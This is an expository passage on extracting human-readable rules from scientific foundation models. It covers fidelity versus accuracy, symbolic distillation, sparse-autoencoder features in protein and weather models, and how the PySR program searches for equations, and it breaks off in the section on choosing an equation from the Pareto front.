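# Extracting symbolic rules from the predictions of scientific foundation models

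## What it means to extract a rule from a scientific model

Rule extraction means fitting a short formula to the predictions of a trained neural network. The formula has to reproduce as many of those predictions as it can in a form that a person can read, criticise and test. Computer scientists have worked on this since the late 1980s. More recently, researchers have applied it to scientific foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad scientific data and then adapted to many prediction tasks.

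Scientific foundation models now predict gene activity, molecular energies and cyclone paths, but they do not come with a theory. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that deep networks often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that science has traditionally favoured. The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) lists interpretability and a lack of causal understanding among the problems with using foundation models in research. A chemist who gets an accurate prediction from a network still cannot see which features of the molecule produced it, or tell whether the next prediction will hold for a molecule unlike any in the training data. An extracted rule might help with both, but it might also mislead, because a rule can describe a network almost perfectly and still be wrong about chemistry.

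### Four models from four sciences

Researchers at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Views differ on which models qualify. The review *Foundation models for high-energy physics* (2025) requires that a model be trained on a large amount of data to build a general internal representation, and that this representation improve results on later tasks compared with starting without it.

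Aurora, a weather model, clearly passes that test. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) first trained Aurora's 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on more than a million hours of atmospheric data to forecast the next six hours. They then fine-tuned it for other jobs, including forecasting air pollution, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. Fine-tuning is a second round of training that adapts a trained network to a particular job, using a smaller dataset and much less computation. On air pollution, the fine-tuned model improved on a copy trained from scratch by 54% on average.

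Aurora is built around a transformer, which cuts its input into pieces, here patches of the atmosphere, and repeatedly updates each piece with a weighted mix of information from other pieces. It computes the weights from the content of the pieces. AlphaGenome, the genomics example, also contains transformers. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 human "tracks", which are position-by-position laboratory readings such as how actively a cell copies a gene. AlphaGenome is a foundation model only in a broad sense, because it learns from laboratory measurements and not from raw sequence alone, but it does predict eleven kinds of output with one network.

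ESMC is a language model that predicts amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. The research organisation Biohub (2026) trained it on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. A companion model turns ESMC's internal representations into three-dimensional protein structures.

UMA, the chemistry example, has a different design. It is a graph neural network, which represents objects such as atoms as nodes and passes messages along the links between them. UMA links any two atoms less than six ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and after several rounds of messages each node carries information about its surroundings. It was trained on about half a billion arrangements of atoms to predict each arrangement's energy and the forces on its atoms (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, *UMA*, 2025).

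### The forms a rule can take

A rule here is any human-readable formula that maps inputs to a prediction. Most rules take one of four forms. Suppose a network predicts whether, and how well, small molecules dissolve in water. The four rules below are made up, but researchers extract rules of each form in practice.

An equation computes a number from measured quantities:

log S = 0.5 − P − 0.004 M

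Here S is the solubility, P measures how strongly the molecule prefers oil to water, and M is its mass.

A decision tree asks a sequence of questions, and each answer determines the next question:

The rule predicts "insoluble" if P is above 3 or the molecule has more than two rings, and "soluble" otherwise.

A logical formula joins true-or-false statements:

soluble if (has a hydroxyl group) AND NOT (has a chain of eight or more carbons)

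The usefulness of a logical formula depends heavily on grounding, which means tying each symbol to something observable in the input. For example, "hydroxyl group" is grounded because it refers to an oxygen atom with a hydrogen atom attached. A formula such as "soluble if unit 17 AND NOT unit 203" is written like a rule, but a chemist can't check it against a molecule because the units are numbers inside the network.

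A sparse sum of named features adds up a few weighted ingredients:

score = 1.4 × (hydroxyl groups) + 0.9 × (charged groups) − 1.1 × (aromatic rings)

"Sparse" means that hundreds of other candidate features have a weight of zero. The features may be quantities that chemists already use, or they may come from the model itself through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. The autoencoder's features still need names, usually assigned by looking at which inputs activate each one. For ESMC, sparse autoencoders produce about 16,000 features, and an automated pipeline writes their descriptions by matching them against protein databases.

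A surrogate is a rule, of any form, fitted to a network's outputs in order to stand in for the network. (Scientists also use the word for the network itself. Wood and colleagues, for example, call UMA a surrogate because it stands in for a slow quantum-mechanical calculation.) A surrogate may offer a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, or a local one, which holds only near a chosen input. A local explanation is easier to get right, but it is also easy to apply too broadly. For example, "Adding a hydroxyl group raises the predicted solubility" may be true of the network's behaviour around one molecule but false around a similar one.

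Rules also differ in complexity, which means their size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of nodes in an equation. Every variable, constant and operation counts as one node, so a × b + 2 has five. Bigger rules can usually fit more closely, so a search tends to return several candidates. For example, a search might return four equations with 3, 7, 9 and 15 nodes and errors of 0.30, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.09. The nine-node equation drops out because the seven-node one is smaller and has a lower error. The remaining three make up the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both error and complexity. Choosing among them takes judgment, such as whether reducing the error by another 0.01 is worth eight more nodes.

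### Rule, model and world

"The rule is 95% correct" can refer to three different measures. Fidelity is how closely the rule's outputs match the neural model's outputs, whether or not the model is right. The model's accuracy is how closely its outputs match measured or true values, and the rule's accuracy is how closely the rule's outputs match those same values. The two accuracies can differ.

The same statistic can be used for any of these comparisons, so published figures are easy to misread. A common one for yes-or-no questions is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures accuracy if the positive cases are molecules that really dissolve, and fidelity if they are molecules that the network labels soluble.

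A rule can describe a model accurately and still be wrong about the world. In a hypothetical case, a model learns to predict which compounds poison fish from a database in which the laboratory that handled most of the poisonous compounds happened to store them as chloride salts. The model's predictions come to depend on chloride, and a researcher extracts the rule "poisonous if the record lists chloride", which matches the model on 99% of compounds. The rule is still wrong about toxicity, because the compounds would be just as poisonous with another harmless ion in place of the chloride. Testing the rule on more records from the same database would not reveal the mistake, because those records reflect the same storage practice.

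A rule can also be scientifically correct but have poor fidelity to the model it was extracted from. Suppose a model trained on pendulums between ten centimetres and one metre long predicts the time of a swing well in that range, but predicts about two seconds for anything longer. A researcher fits T = 2π√(L/g) to its outputs for short pendulums, where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity, and then compares the formula with the model on lengths up to ten metres. At four metres, the formula gives about four seconds and the model gives about two. The formula has poor fidelity over the whole range, even though it is the textbook law for small swings.

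Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* reports both accuracy (how often predictions match the true labels) and fidelity (how often the extracted rule agrees with the network) for TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a network. On a dataset of votes in the US Congress, the network was right 92.2% of the time and the tree 90.8%, and the two agreed on 95.9% of cases. On a dataset of promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the network was right 90.6% of the time, and the tree matched the true labels more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%).

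We can also use those percentages to calculate how many errors the tree and network shared, because with two classes they disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong. The tree repeated about 83% of the network's mistakes on the voting data and about 40% on the promoter data. The promoter tree therefore explains little about why the network went wrong, although the tree's accuracy alone looks respectable.

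The "world" in these comparisons is also an approximation. UMA is trained on results from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical method, so a perfect score would mean agreement with that method, not with laboratory measurements. Similarly, Bodnar and colleagues treat the analyses of an existing European air-quality system as the truth for Aurora's pollution forecasts. A rule extracted from either model is therefore separated from nature by at least two approximations, the model's and that of its reference data.

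### Readable models and importance maps

Extraction starts from a trained network. The alternative is to build a model that people can read by design, such as a small decision tree trained directly on the data or a network with logical structure built into it. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep learning. About 29% extracted symbolic knowledge from trained networks, 26% injected it during training, and 45% built hybrids of neural and symbolic parts. Rule sets and decision trees remained the most common kind of explanation. The case for extraction is weaker when a readable model fitted directly to the data performs as well, as the later section on testing rules against nature discusses.

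Many explanations of neural networks, such as feature-importance maps, are not rules. A feature-importance map assigns each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Avsec and colleagues make such maps for AlphaGenome by mutating letters in the input DNA sequence and recording how the prediction changes. The influential letters often form a binding site for a known protein. This is useful evidence of where the influence lies, but it does not establish what the network computes there.

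Suppose a stretch of DNA has two binding sites, A and B, and a model predicts a gene activity of 10. Deleting either site lowers the prediction to 5, so the importance map shows two equal peaks. The model might be adding 5 for each site, in which case deleting both gives 0. Or it might start from 5 and add another 5 only when both sites are present, in which case deleting both still gives 5. The map is the same in both cases, but the biology would be quite different. In the first case the sites act independently, and in the second the proteins that bind them work only as a pair. A rule must specify which case holds, and deleting both sites can then show if the rule is wrong.

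### From expert systems to symbolic distillation

Researchers wanted to get readable rules out of machines before these networks existed. King traces this goal to two programs that worked directly on data. Meta-DENDRAL, developed at Stanford, used examples to learn rules for interpreting mass spectra. BACON rediscovered the forms of known scientific laws by looking for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities.

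Neural networks added a new problem because the thing to explain was itself learned. Several early methods worked only for networks with a particular architecture or training procedure. Others treated each internal unit as a simple on-off switch, and Craven and Shavlik found that these typically produced rule sets too complicated to understand. In response, they developed TREPAN in the 1990s, which needs no access to the network's internals. It feeds inputs to the network and grows a tree from the outputs. It always expands the branch with the most fidelity to gain, measured as the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network still disagree. An ordinary tree-learning program has fewer examples to learn from as its branches get finer, but TREPAN can generate new inputs and use the network to label them, and it considers at least 1,000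 inputs before each split. In recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 internal nodes on average and were right 91.4% of the time. C4.5, a standard program that learned from the same data without the network, needed 155 nodes to reach 90.3%.

Methods for finding equations developed separately. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical expression that fits the data. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell released Eureqa, a program that made such searches widely available. It generates new equations by repeatedly recombining the better ones it has found. The search becomes impractical when there are many input variables, as there usually are in the data that deep networks handle.

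Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) joined the two lines of work in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. Their method, symbolic distillation, applies symbolic regression to the inputs and outputs of a trained network or one of its parts. Fitting the parts separately makes the search feasible. If a problem splits into two unknown functions with a billion candidate equations each, a joint search covers a billion billion combinations, while separate searches cover two billion equations in total. The researchers therefore trained graph neural networks on simulated particles, recorded the messages passed between pairs of particles, and used Eureqa to fit an equation to the messages. In many cases, the equation was the force law used in the simulation.

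The method relies on inductive bias, the kind of function a learning system tends to choose when several fit the data. A graph network that sums messages from pairs of objects resembles a physical system in which the forces between pairs add up. With this structure alone, the messages for springs in two dimensions had almost no linear relation to the true forces (an R² of 0.032, where 1 is a perfect fit). When Cranmer and colleagues penalised large messages during training, R² rose to 1.000. For charged particles, R² was only 0.004 with the same penalty, and it took a hard limit on the number of message components to raise it to 0.947.

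Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem without a known answer, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.0882, against 0.121 for one designed by hand. In a further test, they withheld the densest 20% of clumps from training. The network had been more accurate than the formula on the training data, but on the withheld clumps its error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.0892. As in the pendulum case, the formula did better outside the training range by departing from the network. However, they had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data after extracting it, so the result is evidence for the form of the equation more than for the network as a source of exact values.

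They used small networks, which they could redesign and retrain until the messages became simple enough to fit. A researcher who downloads a foundation model with a billion parameters can seldom do this, and can usually only choose which outputs to explain and which inputs to try.

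## Choosing what to explain, which inputs to query and which variables to use

Before fitting a rule, a researcher has to decide which output it should reproduce, which inputs to run through the model, and which quantities may appear in the rule. These choices limit what the researcher can conclude from the rule, however well it fits.

### Which output the rule should reproduce

The simplest target is the model's final prediction. GraphCast, a graph neural network from DeepMind, takes the weather now and six hours ago and forecasts the weather six hours ahead. A rule fitted to its forecasts can describe a pattern in the outputs, but it cannot show that GraphCast follows the steps in the rule, because many different computations could give the same outputs.

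If the target is the output of a fine-tuned model, the rule may reflect the fine-tuning data more than the original training. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general chat model to predict protein structures from ESMC's representation of each amino acid, then fine-tuned it to name protein functions. On a function benchmark where 1 is perfect, RumiFold scored 0.683 and a version that skipped the structure training scored 0.638, so most of the performance doesn't require that training. Before attributing a rule to the structure training, a researcher should check whether the rule describes the version without it equally well.

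One model can also have outputs that disagree. For a mouse protein called DORIP1, RumiFold's written answer named a protease (an enzyme that cuts other proteins), while a separate classifier built into the model gave that function a low score. RumiFold therefore has no single prediction for DORIP1, and anyone extracting a rule has to specify which output it describes.

The target can also be a component inside the network, as when Cranmer and colleagues fitted equations to the messages between particles. Many large networks build up their internal state in steps, with each block adding something to a running total:

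new state = old state + F(old state)

A rule for the running total describes the information available at that depth, while a rule for F describes what one block contributes. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* lists separate sets of sparse autoencoders for these two targets at every layer of ESMC, and notes that those trained on a block's contribution give features specific to that layer's computation.

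Researchers can sometimes translate a model's hard-to-read internal states into familiar quantities. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, did this for GraphCast, Aurora and a smaller weather model called ArchesWeather. After each block, they applied a trained linear map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to convert the state into the form that the decoder, the model's final stage, takes as input. The decoder then turned it into a weather map. In all three models, the large-scale weather patterns settled first and the finer detail later. When they skipped all the blocks, the first and last stages still did a significant part of the forecasting, so a rule covering only the blocks in between would leave that part out.

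A model may not use all the information its components contain. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) makes this point about attention, the weights a transformer uses to mix information between positions. The weights may pick out amino acids that interact in the real protein without affecting which sequence the model generates. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the component and check whether the output changes.

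### Which inputs to run through the model

Natural data, such as measured molecules or past weather, are the obvious inputs to start with. They show how the model behaves on the cases it is likely to meet, but variables in natural data tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that a model computes 2·x1 and that x1 equals x2 in every natural sample. A search could then return the rule 2·x2:

| x1 | x2 | Model (2·x1) | Rule (2·x2) |
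|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The rule has perfect fidelity on the first three rows, and would on a million more like them, but at (1, 3) it gives 6 instead of the model's 2. Preferring simpler rules doesn't help, because 2·x1 and 2·x2 both have three nodes. Every rule of the form a·x1 + (2 − a)·x2 fits the natural data perfectly. At (1, 3) such a rule gives 6 − 2a, which equals the model's answer only if a = 2, so this one extra query identifies the right rule in the family.

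Variables in real data are seldom exactly equal, but nearly equal ones cause almost the same problem. If x1 and x2 typically differ by 0.01 and the outputs are around 10, the wrong rule is off by 0.02, or 0.2%. Few researchers would reject a rule over an error that small.

The query at (1, 3) shows what the model computes, but not which variable matters in nature. Both possibilities fitted the training data equally well, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it learned, and a different network might have learned to compute 2·x2. To find out which variable matters in nature, someone would have to measure a real case in which x1 and x2 differ.

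Researchers break up such correlations by perturbing inputs, which means changing part of a real input and running the model again. Lu and colleagues took 1,448 enzymes that RumiFold classified as catalytic and replaced the amino acids that carry out the reaction, along with two neighbours on either side, with alanine, which is small and chemically plain. RumiFold no longer classified 32% of the enzymes as catalytic. Replacing the same number of other amino acids changed the classification for only 3%. Lu and colleagues then kept the altered sequences but put back the internal values the model had originally computed at the catalytic positions. This restored 90% of the lost classifications, which is good evidence that the model uses the information stored at those positions.

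Smaller perturbations gave a much weaker result. RumiFold's answer changed for only 12% of 699 single substitutions that a protein database lists as reducing or abolishing an enzyme's activity, and for 7% of 475 substitutions listed as having no effect. A rule that reproduced these answers perfectly would predict the effects of real mutations poorly. Testing one change at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination, as in the earlier example of two DNA binding sites. In one protein, disrupting two amino acids together lowered RumiFold's catalytic score by 3.4 times the sum of the separate effects.

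Some perturbed inputs could never occur in nature, such as an atmosphere rotated 90° around the globe so that ocean storms sit over land. The model's forecast from such an input may be worthless, but the rotation separates the weather from its usual location, and the two occur together in natural data. A later part of this section describes the results of this test on GraphCast.

Inputs outside the training range are useful for finding out where a model breaks down. Mixing them into the data used for fitting is riskier, because the search then has to fit the breakdown as well. In the pendulum example, fitting on lengths up to ten metres would favour a rule that levels off at about two seconds, which is faithful to the model and wrong about pendulums. It is safer to keep natural, perturbed and out-of-range inputs apart and report the rule's fidelity on each. (The next section covers the choice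 of inputs for local explanations.)

### Which variables the rule may use

The raw inputs are already grounded, but there are usually too many of them. GraphCast's grid has about a million points, each with six quantities at each of 37 atmospheric levels. That makes more than 200 million numbers for a single moment, and a rule that used even a small fraction of them would be too long to read.

Scientists can instead supply descriptors, quantities their field already uses. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) describes the surroundings of each amino acid with 44 numbers, including how sharply the protein's backbone bends and twists nearby. Later sections cover rules built from chemical fragments and from small programs that run over DNA. Descriptors keep a rule short and readable, but the rule can use only the descriptors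 supplied. If the model depends on something else, the search will tend to pick a correlated descriptor instead, as x2 stood in for x1.

The remaining option is to take variables from inside the model, which may include patterns that no one thought to list. Individual units in a network seldom work well for this because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of units. An internal state x is then approximately a sum of a few directions out of many:

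x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, with most of the a's equal to zero

Here each f is a feature's direction and each a is that feature's strength for the current input. A sparse autoencoder estimates both.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Biohub's main autoencoder for ESMC works on layer 60 of the largest version of the model, about three quarters of the way through. At that layer, ESMC represents each amino acid (residue) in a protein with 2,560 numbers. The autoencoder converts these into 16,384 features, of which only 64 are active at any one residue.

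Biohub used a design called TopK, which has two steps. The encoder computes a strength for every feature and keeps only the k largest:

a = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

Here x is the original list of 2,560 numbers, b is a constant offset, and W_enc is a matrix with one row for each feature. TopK sets everything except the 64 largest strengths to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original state from what is left:

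x̂ = W_dec a + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is the offset plus a weighted sum of 64 directions. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over many residues.

An example shows why this can simplify a state. Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6), b = 0 and the three feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, the strengths are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the largest strength, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (1.2, 1.6) exactly, so one feature represents the state instead of two units.

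Other designs replace the fixed limit with a penalty. Setlur and colleagues set negative strengths to zero and minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, and neither formula includes a term for biology. Researchers hope that the resulting features will correspond to meaningful concepts. Settings such as the autoencoder's size also affect which concepts appear. According to Biohub, a small autoencoder might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops.

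### Predicting enzyme function from ESMC's features

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether these features are useful as variables. They collected 4,868 microbial enzymes from 161 classes, averaged each feature over the length of the protein, and recorded which 64 features were strongest. They then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the enzymes and tested it on the rest. The regression scores each class by adding up weighted features.

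| Method | Correct class ranked first |
|---|---|
| Short sequence fragments (three amino acids) | 57.3% |
| ESMC features, present or absent | 78.9% |
| BLASTp (copies the class of a similar known protein) | 80.5% |
| ESMC features, presence and strength combined | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 12.6% of the test enzymes. For those enzymes, the present-or-absent features put the correct class among the top five 62.1% of the time, so they contain information that ordinary sequence comparison misses.

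Hu and colleagues also withheld whole classes from training, one at a time, and tried to predict only which of seven broad groups the withheld enzymes belonged to. Predictions from the features were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for sequence fragments and 14.3% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 68.3% for hydrolases, which break bonds using water, to 22.6% for isomerases, which rearrange a molecule's atoms.

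Hu and colleagues describe the method as needing no task-specific training, but the logistic regression was trained on 3,894 labelled enzymes. The labels came from a database, not from ESMC's output, so the 78.9% measures accuracy, not fidelity. The result shows that ESMC's internal states contain information about enzyme function, but not that ESMC uses this information to predict amino acids. The comparison also lacks a regression on the original 2,560 numbers, so it is unclear whether converting them to sparse features helped or hurt the predictions.

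These features are appealing mainly because they come with descriptions, which a set of GPT-5 agents wrote. The description of the feature most informative about hydrolases mentions the "catalytic triad", three amino acids that work together in many of these enzymes. A biologist can read the 64 active features and their weights for a single enzyme, but the whole classifier has 16,384 features and 161 classes, which make about 2.6 million weights, too many to read. Hu and colleagues warn that the descriptions may contain errors.

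### What GraphCast's features turned out to be

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the same method to GraphCast. GraphCast does only one job, so it is a foundation model only in a loose sense. It is still a good test case because most weather patterns already have names. GraphCast represents the atmosphere on a mesh of 40,962 nodes, each with 512 numbers. MacMillan and Ouellette recorded these numbers halfway through the network for 40 years of weather and trained several autoencoders on them. The one they studied most closely has 4,096 features, 32 of them active at each node.

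Some features followed the daily or yearly cycle, and others marked rainforests or the tropical rain belt. Two appeared to track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, even though sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it from the weather, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice grows and shrinks with the seasons, and GraphCast receives the time of year and incoming sunlight as inputs, so a feature that only follows the seasons could look like one that tracks sea ice. Comparing the same date in years with unusually high and low ice would be a better test.

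The evidence for a tropical-cyclone feature is stronger. MacMillan and Ouellette used each feature on its own to predict which nodes lay inside a cyclone, and compared the predictions with a dataset in which people had marked the storms. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cyclones found, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best feature scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit of the original network. The advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, because a single unit already reached 0.30. No feature detected atmospheric blocking, in which a weather system stalls for days; the best score was 0.1.

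They then changed the strength of the cyclone feature at every six-hour step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. The predicted hurricane grew stronger when they increased the feature and weaker when they decreased it. For moderate changes, the wind and pressure around the eye stayed in physical balance, but the largest increase, 50%, produced a physically impossible runaway storm. The feature therefore affects the forecast realistically only within limits, and a rule that uses it should have the same limits.

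Other features activated on a fixed pattern of mesh nodes whatever the weather. GraphCast's designers built its mesh by repeatedly dividing the triangular faces of a 20-sided solid, and nodes from the early stages have more and longer links than the rest. MacMillan and Ouellette called these grid-locked features spurious and undesirable for interpretation, but left open whether they help or harm the forecast.

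### When a feature's label doesn't match its role

Gu and Last (2026) studied this question on the same autoencoder in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*. To identify grid-locked features, they rotated the input weather around the globe by five angles. A feature that represents weather should move with the weather, while a grid-locked one should stay in place. Six features clearly stayed in place under all five rotations.

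Gu and Last then removed features one at a time and measured the error in GraphCast's 48-hour forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), a standard measure of large-scale weather. Removing one grid-locked feature raised the global error by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but was tied to land had almost no effect. Many of the other grid-locked features mattered less, but this one shows that a feature with no physical meaning can be important to the forecast. A researcher who keeps only the features with sensible names may therefore discard one that the model depends on.

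The audit also examined two features with physical labels, one for convection (rising moist air) and one for near-surface vorticity (rotating air). Both processes help tropical cyclones intensify. Gu and Last assigned the labels by checking which weather variables were unusually high or low where a feature was active. The labels are therefore based on statistical associations, which Gu and Last say don't establish that a feature represents the process it is named after.

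Gu and Last tested the two features on seven cyclones that intensified quickly. A cyclone's central pressure drops as it strengthens. Resetting the convection feature to its normal level for storm-free days removed a median of 2.5 hPa from the forecast drop, and resetting the vorticity feature removed 3.0 hPa. Resetting comparison features that are active about equally often across the globe removed less than 0.1 hPa. This is a weak comparison, because inside the storms those features had only about 2% of the activity of the convection features, so there was little to remove. A stricter control changes the network's state by the same amount in a random direction, but they ran it only for a group of convection features.

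GraphCast tends to make such storms too weak, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. Amplifying the convection feature reduced the pressure error by a median of 51%, but this figure uses the best setting for each storm, chosen after seeing the right answer. For Typhoon Haishen, multiplying the feature's excess activity by 1.5 cut the error from 4.9 to 2.4 hPa, while multiplying it by 2.5 raised the error to 12.9 hPa. When Gu and Last chose the setting for each storm from the other six, the benefit disappeared:

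| Forecast | Median pressure error (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Average error of the other six storms added back | 2.3 |

The vorticity feature passed this test, although a simple statistical correction did slightly better. All these errors are measured against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which GraphCast was trained. The seven storms are more than 40 hPa too weak in ERA5, so a smaller error means closer agreement with ERA5 but not necessarily with the real storm.

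This evidence supports a statement about one feature in GraphCast, whose best setting differs from storm to storm. It does not establish a broader rule about the atmosphere, such as "the storm deepens faster when convection is stronger", although that rule might be true. The feature's strength also depends on the model's inputs. Two days into the forecast of Hurricane Ida, GraphCast was running on its own earlier predictions, and the cyclone feature would have had to be 85% stronger to match its level when the model received ERA5 data at every step. A rule fitted to one kind of run may therefore not work on the other.

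A feature can also have several labels that all pass a statistical test. Setlur and colleagues studied ESM-2, an earlier protein language model, and checked whether the shape of the backbone predicts where each feature is active. They compared each result with the result after shuffling the active positions within each protein. In one layer, 92.8% of the features had a significant association with backbone shape, and 79.2% had one with position in the sequence. Since all their methods together covered 93.5% of the features, at least 78% had both. They caution that a significant association can still be a weak predictor. Features are typically active at about 1% of positions, so even a poor predictor can easily beat chance.

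### Comparing with something untrained

Some apparently meaningful features would appear even if the network had learned nothing. MacMillan and Ouellette trained another autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, and it too had features with daily and yearly cycles, because those cycles are in the weather data. The trained model's features looked much more like weather phenomena, while the random model's features mostly marked particular regions. However, this was a visual comparison of 20 features from each model.

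Studies of language models suggest that the comparison is necessary. A common way to score features is to have one language model describe when a feature is active and then measure how well the description predicts new cases. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports surprisingly similar scores for features from trained networks and from networks with random weights. *SAEBench* (2025) also found only a slight difference between trained and random networks on such scores, but a clear difference on most tests that use known labels. Even on those tests, a high score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A simple classifier applied to the internal state was right 94% of the time with a trained language model and 84% with a random one.

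In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead fixed some of the autoencoder's parts at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and did about as well at changing specific model outputs (0.73 compared with 0.72).

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, to see how many an autoencoder would find. They tested four designs, and each explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK, the design used for ESMC and GraphCast, recovered 43%. All four found mostly the common features, which is a concern for science because a rare feature might correspond to an unusual binding site or an extreme storm.

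Retraining the autoencoder can also change the variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, though they differed only in their random starting values. The overlap was larger for smaller models and smaller autoencoders. A rule that uses "feature 10236" may therefore depend on a feature that has no counterpart in a second autoencoder, even though the model the rule describes hasn't changed.

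For RumiFold, Lu and colleagues trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the values that the model uses to answer a question, and compared the features with known protein annotations. They labelled a feature only if it predicted an annotation on new proteins better than an untrained autoencoder of the same size did. By this standard, 13.7% of the features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained autoencoder.

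The gap shows that training the autoencoder helped, but not that RumiFold itself had learned the labelled concepts. An autoencoder trained directly on the ESMC representations that RumiFold receives had an even higher share of labelled features (21.3%), most of them detectors for protein families. Active sites, where enzymes carry out reactions, provide better evidence of learning inside RumiFold. Of 69 annotated types of active site, 7 had their own feature in the ESMC input, 13 in RumiFold after its structure training and a first round of function training, and 19 after a final round of fine-tuning on function labels. Lu and colleagues did not remove or amplify any of these features, so it is still untested whether RumiFold's answers depend on them.

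## Fitting an equation to a model's outputs

After choosing an output, a set of inputs and a list of variables, a researcher puts the data for fitting an equation in a table. Each row holds the variables for one input and the network's output for that input. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that calculates the last column from the others. Scientists use the same method on laboratory measurements, but here a low error means high fidelity to the network, not high accuracy in describing nature. A network is in some ways easier to study than nature, because it usually gives the same output for the same input, and the researcher can add rows to the table by running it on more inputs.

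### How PySR searches for an equation

PySR is an open-source symbolic regression program by Miles Cranmer, who also led the particle study described earlier. The user supplies the table and a list of permitted operators, such as +, × and sin. If the right equation needs an operator that isn't on the list, PySR can only approximate that equation.

PySR stores each equation as a tree. For x·x + 1, the top node is the plus sign, one branch holds x·x and the other holds 1. Any branch can replace any other, so it is easy to change an equation without producing an invalid one.

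To fit an equation to a network's outputs, PySR starts with simple random equations and keeps them in separate groups called populations. According to PySR's *API Reference*, the default is 31 populations of 27 equations each. Within each population, PySR repeatedly holds a tournament among 15 randomly drawn equations. It compares their fitness, which depends on error and size, and the fittest equation wins with a probability of 98.2%. If the fittest loses, the next fittest has the same chance, and so on down the list.

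PySR then copies the winner and changes the copy. Most changes are mutations, which add or delete a node, replace an operator or switch to another variable. A mutation might turn x·x + 1 into x·x + x. About 3% of the time, PySR instead performs a crossover, in which two equations exchange branches. For example, replacing the 1 in x·x + 1 with the whole of 1.7·x gives x·x + 1.7·x, which has the right form but the wrong constant.

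Random changes would take a long time to turn a constant of 1.7 into exactly 2, so PySR passes some equations to a standard numerical optimiser, which adjusts their constants to reduce the error without changing their form. PySR also simplifies equations, for example by rewriting x + x + x as 3·x, and copies good ones into other populations. It keeps a record of the best equation found at each size, and the Pareto front comes from this record. By default, it also tracks how common each size is in the populations, so that long equations don't crowd out short ones.

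The user can build scientific knowledge into the search. For example, PySR can count a sine as three nodes instead of one, forbid a sine inside another sine, or heavily penalise an equation that adds metres to seconds. These settings influence the result as much as the choice of variables does. Two searches of the same table can also return different equations by chance, unless the user fixes the random seed and turns off parallel processing.

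### Choosing one equation from the Pareto front

PySR scores each equation on the front by how much it improves on the next smaller one:

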